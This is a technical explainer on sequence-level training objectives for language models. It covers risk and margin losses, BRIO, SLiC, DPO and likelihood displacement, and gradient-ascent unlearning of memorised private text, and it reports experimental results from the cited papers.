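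Ranking losses lower the probability of worse outputs relative to better ones. They depend on ratios between probabilities, so they work on whole sequences, unlike the unlikelihood loss.

### Lowering the expected error

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models to lower their average error, or risk. Nobody can list every possible translation of a sentence, so they worked with a sample:

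1. Draw 100 translations from the model, add the human translation and remove duplicates.
2. Give each candidate an error, which is its BLEU score with the sign reversed.
3. Raise each candidate's probability to the power α and divide by the sum over all candidates, so that the candidates' shares add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the average error, weighted by these shares.

The errors are constants during the step, so the metric doesn't need a derivative.

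Dividing by the sum makes the push on each candidate depend on how its error compares with the average. The gradient weight on a candidate is α × share × (its error − the average error). Candidates with above-average error get a positive weight and become less likely, while those with below-average error become more likely. The table applies this formula to the paper's three-candidate example, with α set to 1.

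| Candidate | Error | Share, poor model | Weight | Share, better model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.7 | −0.12 |
| B | −0.3 | 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.07 |

The average error is −0.50 for the poor model and −0.83 for the better one. Candidate C's error is exactly average for the poor model, so training doesn't push it up or down. For the better model, the same translation is worse than average, so training pushes it down. The weights always add up to zero, and if all the candidates are equally bad, training doesn't push any of them. Without the division, every weight would have the same sign, so training would push all the candidates in the same direction.

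The exponent α had a large effect. If two translations differ by 10 in log-probability, one is about 22,000 times as likely as the other, and with α at 1 it would take almost the whole share. With α at 0.005, the value Shen and colleagues chose, its share is only 5% larger than the other's. At 0.1, the model's BLEU score fell sharply.

Minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-English test sets, and by about 1.5 points on English-French and English-German. Two human evaluators compared 100 Chinese-English translations and preferred the new model's in about 54% of cases and the old model's in about 23%. However, training on one metric can worsen another. When Shen and colleagues trained on TER, which counts the edits needed to correct a translation, TER improved from 60.85 to 53.83, but NIST, a relative of BLEU, fell from 8.26 to 6.02. Training on BLEU improved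 all three metrics, and improved TER slightly more than training on TER did.

### How much the form of the loss matters

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, compared risk with four other sequence-level losses on German-English translation. They combined each with label smoothing, a version of likelihood training that reserves a little probability for every token other than the correct one. Most of the losses replace the human translation with the best of the model's own candidates.

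| Loss | What it compares | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | – | 31.78 |
| Label smoothing alone | – | 32.23 |
| Max-margin | Best candidate with the model's favourite | 32.55 |
| Multi-margin | Best candidate with every other | 32.59 |
| Sequence likelihood | Best candidate's share of the total | 32.68 |
| Softmax-margin | The same, with extra weight on bad candidates | 32.71 |
| Risk | All candidates, by error | 32.84 |

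The standard deviation between runs was about 0.1, so the sequence-level losses all beat label smoothing, but they differ little from one another. The gains are much smaller than the Chinese-English ones. When Edunov and colleagues applied risk to an older, weaker type of network, BLEU rose by 2.75 points, so a good part of the earlier improvement may have come from starting with a weaker model.

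The candidates should also be recent. Risk training reached 32.85 BLEU with new candidates at every step, compared with 32.44 with candidates generated once before training. A fixed set can soon stop being useful, because the model may learn to tell its members apart after a single update. However, generating the set once was 26 times faster, and most later methods did this despite the lower score.

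The loss depends only on the candidates' shares, so it stays the same if every candidate becomes a thousand times less likely. Edunov and colleagues saw something similar when they added the human translation to the candidates. The model learned to give low probability to nearly everything, including its own outputs, while keeping the human translation slightly ahead, so they left the human translation out. Shen and colleagues had included it and did not report the problem.

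### A margin between two outputs

A margin loss takes two outputs for the same input and requires the better one to lead by a fixed amount:

loss = max(0, margin − log P(better) + log P(worse))

Suppose the better of two summaries has a log-probability of −42, the worse one has −40, and the margin is 10. The loss is 10 + 42 − 40 = 12. The gradient weight is +1 on the worse summary, as in gradient ascent, and −1 on the better one, as in likelihood training. Both weights stay constant until the better summary's log-probability is 10 higher than the worse one's, and then they drop to zero. If each update raised the better summary's log-probability by one and lowered the worse one's by one, training on this pair would stop after six updates, at −36 and −46.

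The margin therefore works as a stopping rule, like the one He and Glass used for malicious replies. Their rule took effect once the reply had become rare, while the margin depends only on the gap. All the end points below have a loss of zero.

| | Better | Worse | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −42 | −40 | 12 |
| Better rises, worse falls | −36 | −46 | 0 |
| Only the worse falls | −42 | −52 | 0 |
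| Both fall | −60 | −70 | 0 |
| Both rise | −28 | −38 | 0 |

If the probabilities of both summaries fall, the better one becomes 66 million times less likely. For a summary of 20 tokens, the typical probability per token drops from 0.12 to 0.05. The lost probability goes to tokens that appear in neither summary at those positions, and the loss does nothing to ensure that those tokens are sensible. If both probabilities rise, the bad summary becomes more likely than before, so the loss fails when the aim is to suppress it.

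Comparing two outputs helps avoid lowering the probability of harmless tokens. If the two texts begin with the same words, those words have the same probability in both, so their gradients cancel exactly. In Tuan and Wang's pair of sentences, which differ only in the last word, the loss acts only on that word. After the first difference, the contexts differ too, so the gradients of later shared words cancel only partly.

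### BRIO and SLiC step by step

BRIO applies margins to a ranked list of summaries:

1. BART writes 16 summaries of each training article by diverse beam search, which forces groups of beams to differ from each other.
2. A program sorts the summaries by ROUGE.
3. Each summary gets a score, which is its log-probability divided by a power of its length.
4. The margin loss applies to all 120 pairs, with a margin proportional to the difference in rank.
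5. Training adds the likelihood loss on the human summary, and multiplies the ranking loss by 100.

On the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, the score is a summary's log-probability divided by the square of its length in tokens, and the margin is 0.001 per rank. For 60-token summaries, the divisor is 3,600, so each rank requires a lead of 3.6 in log-probability. The best of the 16 summaries has to lead the worst, 15 ranks below, by 54.

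After training, the model gave the better of two summaries the higher probability about 80% of the time, and wider beams now improved its summaries instead of making them worse. BRIO also removed a fault that BART had learned from likelihood training. Some of the human summaries contain the phrase "click here", and BART wrote it in 96 of its test summaries, while the BRIO model never did. Liu and colleagues think this is because summaries with the phrase seldom score well on ROUGE. The ranking loss can therefore suppress a phrase even if nobody has labeled it as unwanted.

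Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, proposed sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which is simpler:

1. Take a model that has finished ordinary fine-tuning, and have it write 15 candidates for each training example by beam search. It does this only once.
2. Score each candidate by how closely the model's internal representation of it matches that of the human text, over spans of one, two, four and eight tokens.
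3. Draw pairs of candidates and apply the margin loss, with a margin of 10 and no correction for length.
4. Add a penalty on the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, measured on the human text.

Ranking by the similarity score worked about as well as ranking by ROUGE, and it avoids directly optimising the metric later used to evaluate the model. The choice of loss also made little difference. In ablations on four summarisation datasets, average ROUGE rose by 4.27% with SLiC's fixed margin, 3.63% with a margin that depends on the difference in similarity, 3.49% with BRIO's ranked list and 3.47% with a risk loss.

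The main results of SLiC and BRIO are below. SLiC's model has two billion parameters. BRIO's models are smaller, with about 400 million for BART and about 570 million for PEGASUS, which BRIO used on XSum.

| Dataset | Method | ROUGE-1 before | ROUGE-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | BRIO | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| CNN/DailyMail | SLiC | 44.31 | 47.97 |
| XSum (BBC articles) | BRIO | 47.46 | 49.07 |
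| XSum (BBC articles) | SLiC | 49.57 | 49.77 |
| Reddit stories | SLiC | 28.73 | 32.03 |

SLiC also reduced repetition, although its loss has no term that targets repetition. In the Reddit experiments with a smaller model, the share of summaries with a phrase repeated back to back fell from 0.90% to 0.12%, close to the 0.09% in human summaries. All these results come from automatic metrics, which score a summary by its similarity to one human summary.

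### Removing the anchoring term

The anchoring term is the part of the loss that keeps the model close to good text, by likelihood training or a KL penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained with the ranking loss alone, the model could no longer write summaries. It could still rank them, and when it chose among BART's candidates it reached a ROUGE-1 of 47.28, not far below the full method. A model can put given texts in the right order without assigning a sensible probability to every next token, which it needs to do to write. Raising the weight on the ranking loss from 100 to 1,000 also lowered ROUGE-1, from 47.78 to 46.83.

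The other papers found much less damage from leaving out the anchoring term or token-level loss. SLiC improved ROUGE by 3.48% without its anchoring term and by 4.06% to 4.09% with it, so about 85% of the gain remained. In Edunov and colleagues' experiments, training on risk alone raised BLEU from 32.21 to 32.45, and adding the token-level loss raised it to 32.85.

BRIO can require a larger gap than SLiC, which may explain why it depends more on its anchor. SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once the gap is 10, while BRIO can require a gap of 54 between the best and worst summaries, so it pushes for longer, with a weight that doesn't shrink. None of the papers tested this explanation, and the methods differ in other ways.

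Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when both outputs move together. Let g_b and g_w be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the better and the worse output. One small step on a margin loss changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to:

- better: ‖g_b‖² − g_b·g_w
- worse: g_b·g_w − ‖g_w‖²

The product g_b·g_w measures how much raising the probability of one output also raises the other's, and it tends to be large when the texts are similar. Suppose ‖g_b‖² is 4, ‖g_w‖² is 9 and the product is 5. The better output then changes by −1 and the worse by −4, so the gap grows as intended, but both outputs become less likely.

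Adding an anchoring term on the better output, with weight λ, multiplies the first term in each line by 1 + λ. With λ at 0.5, the change is +1 for the better output and −1.5 for the worse one, as intended. With λ at 1, the changes are +3 and +1, so the worse output also becomes more likely. No single value of λ is safe for every pair, so it has to be chosen to suit the data.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on summarising Reddit posts, the better summary became steadily more likely under SLiC's loss and three others that include a term to directly raise the probability of a chosen text. Under DPO, which has no such term, both summaries became less likely. Yuan and colleagues' version of SLiC applies the term to the better output, while the original applies it to the human text.

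### Human judgements instead of a metric

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) replaced the similarity score with human preferences, using 64,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The margin was 1, and the anchoring term was the likelihood loss on either a human summary or the model's best-ranked output.

The pairs came from two sources. The direct version trains on summaries that other models wrote and people compared. In the sample-and-rank version, the model writes eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model trained on the human choices picks the winners in a knockout tournament. The table shows how often the ranking model preferred the output of a 770-million-parameter generation model to the human summary.

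| Training | Preferred to the human summary | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further fine-tuning on the best of eight outputs | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank | 86.2% | 38.0 |

The further fine-tuning used only winning summaries, so the additional gain under sample-and-rank suggests that the model also learned from the losing ones, although the training differed in other ways too. The ranking model's scores favor the last row, since the same model picked the training pairs. But people also preferred the SLiC-HF summaries. Across 100 posts, they chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four 73% of the time, and the human-written one 13%.

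In the direct version, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer despite the anchoring term, so Zhao and colleagues had to pick a good checkpoint from partway through training. They suspect the cause is text from other models, which differs from what their own model writes. That fits the weakness of the margin, because a model can learn to separate two given texts without improving its own outputs.

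Judges also compared SLiC-HF with an earlier six-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with PPO. They preferred SLiC-HF by 66% to 34%, but its summaries were somewhat longer, and at equal length the two models did about equally well. SLiC-HF is more practical to train because it keeps only one model in memory, compared with four for PPO, and can generate and rank all its candidates beforehand.

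### Use in 2025 and 2026

Minimum risk training was still used for specialised tasks in 2026, when *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* (2026) applied it to small models that write structured reports, where the quality of the complete report matters more than any single token. In summarisation, *BRIDO* (2025) followed BRIO.

SLiC's margin loss is easy to obtain but is now used mostly as a baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to select it with a single setting in TRL, a software library for training language models. TRL's version measures each output's probability against a reference model and has no anchoring term, so it differs from the loss in the original experiments. *AMaPO* (2025) and *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) both include SLiC among the older methods they compare with.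 *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the loss to estimate which training pairs are worth keeping, and a pair that already meets the margin has an estimated influence of exactly zero.

Newer work on margin losses still uses a separate term for good text. *SLIME* (2026) combines a margin term, whose gradient vanishes beyond a set gap between the two outputs, with a term that raises the probability of the better output and another that regulates the probability of the worse one. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) started with SimPO, a smooth margin loss on the average log-probability per token. SimPO alone sometimes made the model stray from the instructions in its prompt, so the developers added the ordinary likelihood loss.

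## Learning from pairs of preferred and rejected replies

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of data as SLiC-HF, a prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply. SLiC-HF stops pushing down the rejected reply once the gap between the two replies reaches a fixed margin, while DPO's push fades smoothly as the gap grows. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method as a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies people prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a KL penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference model.

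### DPO's loss and its gradient weight

The second stage of RLHF has a known ideal result. The best model gives each reply its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for the reward gives:

reward = β log(P/P_ref) + a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt

The reward model assumes that people choose one reply over another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid. The shared term cancels in the difference, so the language model's own probabilities can take the place of a separate reward model. DPO measures how much each reply's log-probability has changed since the reference model, and takes the difference:

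g = change for the preferred reply − change for the rejected reply

loss = −log σ(βg)

The derivative of the loss with respect to g is −β σ(−βg), and the gradient of g is the gradient of the preferred reply's log-probability minus that of the rejected reply's. The gradient weight on the rejected reply is therefore:

w = β σ(−βg)

The weight on the preferred reply is −w. DPO and gradient ascent both lower the probability of the rejected reply, but DPO's weight shrinks as the gap grows, while gradient ascent's stays at 1. The table shows the sigmoid for the two values of β that Rafailov and colleagues used for most of their training.

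| Gap g | Sigmoid, β = 0.1 | Sigmoid, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (wrong direction) | 0.88 | almost 1 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.007 | about 10^(−11) |

If both replies have 100 tokens, a gap of 50 requires raising the log-probability of each token in the preferred reply by an average of only 0.25 and lowering it by the same amount in the rejected reply.

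Because the gap is measured relative to the reference model, the push can fade while the model still gives the rejected reply the higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected reply a log-probability 60 higher than the preferred one. When the gap reaches 50, the rejected reply is still ahead by 10, but the sigmoid is down to 0.007. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that differences of this size are common. Under Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probability difference between the two replies had a standard deviation of about 47, and nearly half the pairs fell in the region where DPO optimises a different objective from RLHF. Much of that spread probably comes from length, since longer replies have lower probabilities. The model therefore hasn't always failed when it gives the rejected reply the higher probability.

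### The baseline called unlikelihood

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline that they call unlikelihood and attribute to Welleck and colleagues. Its loss is −log P(preferred) + α log P(rejected), with α between 0 and 1, which combines ordinary training on the preferred reply with gradient ascent on the rejected one. Welleck and colleagues' 2019 loss instead shrinks toward zero as the unwanted token becomes less likely. With α = 1, the baseline is DPO without the sigmoid, so the training signal to widen the gap between the two log-probabilities is as strong when the gap is 50 as at the start of training.

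Rafailov and colleagues tested the unlikelihood baseline fully only on their simplest task, in which GPT-2-large had to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, which gave six pairs per opening. They trained the baseline with α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and plotted each model's sentiment reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. The paper plots the baseline's results on that chart but doesn't give their numerical values.

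The unlikelihood baseline failed on summarisation. Its summary of a Reddit post about a relationship was the word "girl" followed by "when" dozens of times. Another, of a post about accidentally kicking an old woman, began with a few relevant words before repeating "when". Rafailov and colleagues left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its replies were generally meaningless, which they attributed to unconstrained likelihood minimisation. On the same summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

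The repeated word fits Garg and colleagues' account of how gradient ascent ends, so the failure is good evidence for DPO's fading weight. Rafailov and colleagues did not run the 2019 loss, so their result does not show how that loss would behave.

### Tuan and Wang's comparison

Tuan and Wang compared DPO with the 2019 loss, applied to each token of the rejected reply, and with ExMATE ("exponential maximizing average treatment effect"), a loss from their earlier work. ExMATE adds βG to the likelihood loss on the preferred reply, where G is the geometric mean of the rejected reply's token probabilities.

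G is the inverse of the rejected reply's perplexity, so it doesn't shrink as the reply gets longer. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.5, G is 0.5 at any length. The gradient weight on the reply's average log-probability per token is βG. ExMATE is therefore a version of the linear loss that still works on whole sequences.

The three losses differ most on words that appear in both replies. In Tuan and Wang's example pair, "I'm doing great today" is preferred and "I'm doing great yesterday" is rejected. Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.95 and β is 1.

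- **Unlikelihood:** the likelihood loss raises the logit of "great" by 0.05 and the penalty lowers it by 0.95, so it falls by 0.90.
- **ExMATE:** the logit rises slightly, because the penalty's weight, G, is always below the likelihood loss's weight of 1.
- **DPO:** the two gradients cancel, and the logit doesn't move.

Tuan and Wang think this strong push on shared words is one reason unlikelihood training easily breaks a model's language. The unlikelihood gradient with respect to the logits can't exceed p, by the inequality given earlier, although they describe the gradient as exploding.

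One study measured the perplexity of the preferred replies and their "agility", the probability of the good example minus that of the bad one. Its first dataset, CausalDialogue, uses the same reply as the good example after one conversation and the bad example after a slightly different one, so the model has to learn which conversation the reply belongs to. The study trained T5 models on this dataset for five epochs. Unlikelihood training improved agility but had a higher perplexity than likelihood training. ExMATE improved both measures, while DPO had high perplexity and no agility.

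Tuan and Wang attribute DPO's failure to the difference between the two probabilities, which was below 10^(−26). That can't be the whole reason, since DPO depends on probability ratios and its sigmoid starts at 0.5 for any pair. A better explanation is that the same reply has nearly the same gradient after two similar conversations, so the gradients cancel when DPO subtracts one from the other. DPO also has no likelihood term, which presumably left the models' perplexity on dialogue almost unchanged.

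Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained for one epoch on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. DPO reached by far the highest agility but had much worse perplexity, even when it followed ordinary fine-tuning. ExMATE had the lowest perplexity and only slightly better agility than the remaining methods. GPT-4 preferred ExMATE to plain DPO by 47% to 40%, but preferred ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO to ExMATE by 36% to 32%. ExMATE followed by DPO did best, beating ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO by 56% to 38%. In this experiment, ExMATE therefore helped mainly as a better starting point for DPO.

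### How the preferred reply becomes less likely

Like the margin losses, DPO depends only on the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities, so both probabilities can fall. If the preferred reply's log-probability drops by 30 and the rejected reply's by 80, the gap grows by 50 and the gradient is close to zero, but the preferred reply is about 10^13 times less likely than under the reference model.

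Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that any model that gives the rejected replies a probability approaching zero minimises the loss, even if the preferred replies keep only a very small probability. They assume that no reply appears in two pairs and that the model can set each reply's probability freely. Changing β affects how fast training approaches these solutions, but not the solutions themselves.

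The proof doesn't explain why training would reach a bad solution instead of a good one. If DPO updated the logits directly, every step would raise the preferred reply's probability. That probability can fall only because the two replies share parameters, which links their probabilities, as Yuan and colleagues showed for margin losses.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Unintentional Unalignment* how this happens inside the model, and named the result likelihood displacement. If "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the output vector of "No" minus that of "Never". The subtraction removes most of what the two similar vectors share, here the negative meaning, so moving in the remaining direction may raise the probability of a quite different word.

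A toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), and the table shows what happens when training moves the hidden state by half that vector.

| Token | Output vector | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.41 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | 0.30 | −1.5 | 0.08 |
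| Yes | (−2, 1) | 0.10 | +1.5 | 0.51 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss demands, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted probability to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". When the two answers were opposites, such as "Yes" and "No", the probability of the preferred token could also fall sharply, but the gains went mostly to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

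For longer replies, they derived a similarity score called CHES. It adds up the hidden states along each reply, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred reply's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, each group with a different score, and preferred replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits separating the two replies, which had been suggested earlier as a predictor, did not predict how much probability the preferred replies lost.

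### Safety training that made models less safe

To see whether displacement matters in practice, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. If only one reply was a refusal, it was the preferred one; otherwise, a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

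The models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both replies were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another resembles training it to prefer "No" over "Never", and probability moved from refusals to compliance. Razin and colleagues saw the same damage when they trained separately on pairs of two compliant replies.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates. Adding a likelihood term on the preferred reply also kept refusal rates from dropping, but raised them less than filtering did. Human-labelled replies from a varied set of models caused no displacement. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO usually works. The danger is greatest when a model already behaves fairly well and generates both replies, because they then tend to be alike.

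Later work disagrees somewhat about whether one pair is enough to cause displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred reply and lowered that of the rejected one, and suggests that displacement may come from "semantic spillover" between examples. Both findings can be right, because that experiment took one step on deliberately contrasting replies from ChatGPT-4o, while Razin and colleagues trained for longer, often on near-synonyms. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also derives a fall in the preferred reply's probability when the two replies are similar, and adds that the outcome depends on their initial probabilities.

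### Remedies

The most common remedy is to add the likelihood loss on the preferred reply, but its weight is hard to choose, according to *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025). DPO's own weight on the preferred reply is at most β, or 0.1, so a likelihood term with the usual weight of 1 is at least ten times as strong, and the gap widens as DPO's weight shrinks during training. In the paper's test on a small Qwen model, trained for 100 epochs on 1% of a preference dataset, the combined loss pushed the probability of the preferred replies towards 100% and moved the model far from its reference.

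Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected reply's probability in the loss with an average of the current and reference probabilities. However unlikely the rejected reply becomes, this average can't fall below half the reference probability. Lowering the rejected reply's probability can therefore add at most log 2, or 0.69, to the gap, and any further increase has to come from raising the preferred reply's probability. The drawback is that the loss almost stops pushing the rejected reply down once it is a hundred times less likely than under the reference model, and a hundredfold drop is very small for a long reply.

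Cho and colleagues compared these losses on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DPOP, another variant, adds a penalty when the model being trained gives the preferred reply a lower probability than the reference model does.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion | GSM8K, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
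| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO wins every column, but by at most 2.5 points over DPO, and each configuration ran only once.

*BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces DPO's gap with the smaller of the preferred reply's gain and the rejected reply's drop. If the preferred reply has gained 2 and the rejected one has dropped 30, DPO uses a gap of 32, while BPO uses 2 and trains only on the preferred reply. On five maths benchmarks, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 46.7% with BPO, 44.9% with DPOP, 44.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 41.0% with DPO. BPO's gain over DPO is therefore 5.7 points. The abstract gives it as 11.7, but that is the gain over the untrained model. Of the 5.7 points, 4.7 come from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems of which BPO solved nine and DPO two.

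Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. They show that DPO's loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the replies in the training data. An ideal model under that narrower penalty can give those replies 37% or less of their reference probability. Their version, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest when a reply keeps its reference probability.

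In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries for four epochs with either DPO or SquaredPO. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The SquaredPO model's rate stayed at about 51%. Of the preferred replies that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred replies still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.

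A win rate of 51% also means that SquaredPO barely improved on the model it started from, possibly because the sigmoid in its formula shrinks so quickly. At β = 0.01, the value in these experiments, the sigmoid drops to about 10^(−11) once the rejected reply's log-probability has fallen by 6, even if the preferred reply's hasn't changed, whereas DPO's sigmoid would still be 0.49. SquaredPO's resistance to overtraining may therefore come largely from stopping early.

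Optimising a fixed DPO-style loss on pairs where the preference is weak or noisy can cause displacement. For such pairs, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instead proposes trying out changes to the parameters and favouring those that make the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely.

There is little evidence so far that any variant is generally better than DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 variants beat DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. The paper's own experiments added a likelihood term to standard DPO, which largely stopped the preferred replies from losing probability.

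## Erasing memorised text by gradient ascent

Preference training needs a better reply to compare with the bad one, but someone who asks a developer to remove their home address from a model can supply only the text to be removed. European and Californian privacy laws give people a right to make such requests. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, by Joel Jang and colleagues, cites the South Korean chatbot Iruda, which gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. In 2021, Iruda became the first AI system to face a lawsuit under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act.

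The sure way to remove a text from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves like the retrained one, using a small fraction of the computation. Jang and colleagues estimate that pretraining a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes about 3.5 million times as much computation as their method needs to unlearn 32 passages.

Matching a model retrained without the text is a stricter aim than keeping the text out of the output. If asked about a person it has never read about, a retrained model would still write a fluent answer, probably a wrong one. A model that replies with blank space leaks nothing but doesn't behave like the retrained model. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, pursue only the weaker aim. They train on examples of bad answers, without good answers to the same prompts, and accept nonsensical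 replies as the best result such data allow.

### Reversing the loss until a passage looks unseen

Jang and colleagues worked with GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. Their targets were 200-token passages from the Pile that other researchers had found fairly easy to extract. The procedure is short:

1. Put all the target passages in one batch.
2. Take one gradient ascent step on the batch.
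3. Measure how well the model still remembers the passages, using two scores.
4. Stop when both scores are no higher than the model's averages on 10,000 passages that it never saw in training.

The first score, memorisation accuracy, is the share of positions where the model's top prediction is the true next token, given the real text so far. The second, extraction likelihood, simulates an attack by someone who knows the beginning of a passage. The model continues the passage greedily from every starting point, and the score is the average share of 10-grams in its continuations that also occur in the real remainder.

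For the largest model, the stopping thresholds were 34.0% for memorisation and 5.5% for extraction. Unseen text scores as high as 34% on memorisation because many words in any passage are easy to guess. Pushing memorisation to zero would therefore take it well below the level of a model that had never seen the text.

The table shows the effect of forgetting 32 passages, averaged over five random choices of passages. The benchmark column is average accuracy on nine language and reasoning tests, and the dialogue column is F1 against human replies on four sets of conversations.

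| Model | Memorisation | Extraction | Benchmarks | Dialogue F1 | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 77.4% → 27.4% | 30.9% → 1.0% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2% → 30.4% | 67.6% → 1.9% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4% → 31.0% | 70.4% → 1.6% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

All 32 passages share one batch, so each epoch is a single update, and the largest model forgot the passages in about 11 gradient steps. Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models unlearn better, since they needed fewer steps and lost less performance.

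The benchmark scores understate the damage. In most of the nine tests, the model chooses among given answers, which it may still do after its writing has deteriorated. The smallest model lost 3.5 points on the benchmarks, but its perplexity on the Pile rose from 17.8 to 577.6, and in one of the five runs its dialogue score fell to zero. Even the largest model's perplexity rose from 10.4 to 17.9. Jang and colleagues think that ascent flattens the distribution while mostly leaving the top prediction in place, an explanation that fits the larger models better than the smallest.

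A passage can also pass the test when the model continues it badly. In one example, the model originally completed an illustrator's blog page word for word. After unlearning, it kept repeating "I've been working on it for a while now". This output shares nothing with the original text, so it counts as successful forgetting.

Lee, Rim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* that the stopping rule also has a gap, because both scores depend only on the token the model ranks first. Suppose each true digit of a four-digit number ranks second, with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding never produces the number, but sampling would produce it about once in 120 attempts. Lee and colleagues propose averaging the probabilities of the true tokens instead.

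### How much a model can forget at once

Forgetting 128 passages in one batch seriously damaged models of every size. The 2.7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score fell from 52.3% to a mean of about 44% over five runs, and to 34.8% in the worst run. In that run, its accuracy on LAMBADA, the last-word prediction test, fell from 62.2% to 0.4%.

When Jang and colleagues split the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and erased one group after another, the model's performance barely dropped. The first groups stayed forgotten, and each later group took only one or two updates, possibly because the passages resembled each other. The total number of updates doesn't explain why this did less damage than erasing all 128 at once, because erasing in groups took more updates.

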